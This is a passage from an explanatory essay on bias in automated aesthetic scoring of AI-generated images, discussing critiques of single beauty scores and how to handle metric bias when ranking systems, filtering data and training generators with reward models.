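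Taylor and colleagues reject the search for a better universal beauty score because they think any single number for aesthetic quality will be deeply flawed. They would replace such scores with descriptive measures, such as how photorealistic a picture is, so that developers have to state which qualities they want. They doubt companies will welcome this, since a company that advertises the best model gains little by admitting that different models suit different purposes.

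Guo and colleagues reach a similar position with a different argument. They borrow the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen's idea of value capture, in which a simple number replaces a richer value, as when someone pursues a step count instead of health. They accept that a generator may follow common taste by default, but want explicit requests to override it. They answer the objection that pleasing the majority is practical by noting that some existing generators already make both conventional and deliberately ugly pictures well.

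A developer who splits a score into separate measures must still combine them to decide whether to keep a picture. Splitting the score doesn't guarantee variety either. VisionReward adds up separate ratings for features such as lighting and emotion, and Guo and colleagues criticise it for overvaluing brightness and cheerfulness. The advantage of separate measures is that people can see the weights and dispute them or set their own.

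### Ranking, filtering and training

When comparing systems, it usually makes sense to keep the established metric and report its bias separately. Suppose two systems are equally good, 70% of one system's outputs mention women and 50% of the other's do, and the metric scores outputs that mention women 0.2 standard deviations higher. The first system's average is 0.04 standard deviations higher, which is less than the standard error of the difference with 1,000 outputs each. If a ranking is close enough for this to matter, evaluators can correct the averages using human ratings of a sample from each group. A leaderboard for image generators should also show separate scores for different qualities, so readers can weigh them for themselves.

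Filtering needs a fairer score for each output, so a separate bias report isn't enough. The developer should first compare the available metrics on equally good outputs, at the threshold they plan to use. A looser threshold also helps. In the example above, keeping half of the outputs instead of a tenth reduces the ratio from 1.42 to 1.17. If no available metric is good enough, the developer should correct one. Using a different threshold for each group could equalise the results, but only if the developer knows which group every output mentions or shows.

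A filter that passes groups at equal rates may still cause harm. The LAION predictor's filter kept a disproportionate number of images whose captions mention women, and Taylor and colleagues warn that including more such images in training data may make it easier to generate sexual images without consent. They raise a similar concern about independent artists, whose work the filter also favours but who may not want it used for training.

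The case for debiasing is strongest in training, where a generator can repeatedly exploit a small preference in the reward. Here a developer should correct the reward and, where possible, collect new preference data that includes pairs of equally good outputs differing only in the group. Comparability with old scores matters little, because nobody needs to compare a training reward with one from an earlier paper. But a corrected reward can still have faults that nobody looked for. In Xu's tests, for example, PickScore gave strongly blurred photographs higher scores than the originals. Limiting how far training can move the generator reduces the damage from such faults. The developer should also test the generator's outputs before and after training, using a measure that was not used in the reward.
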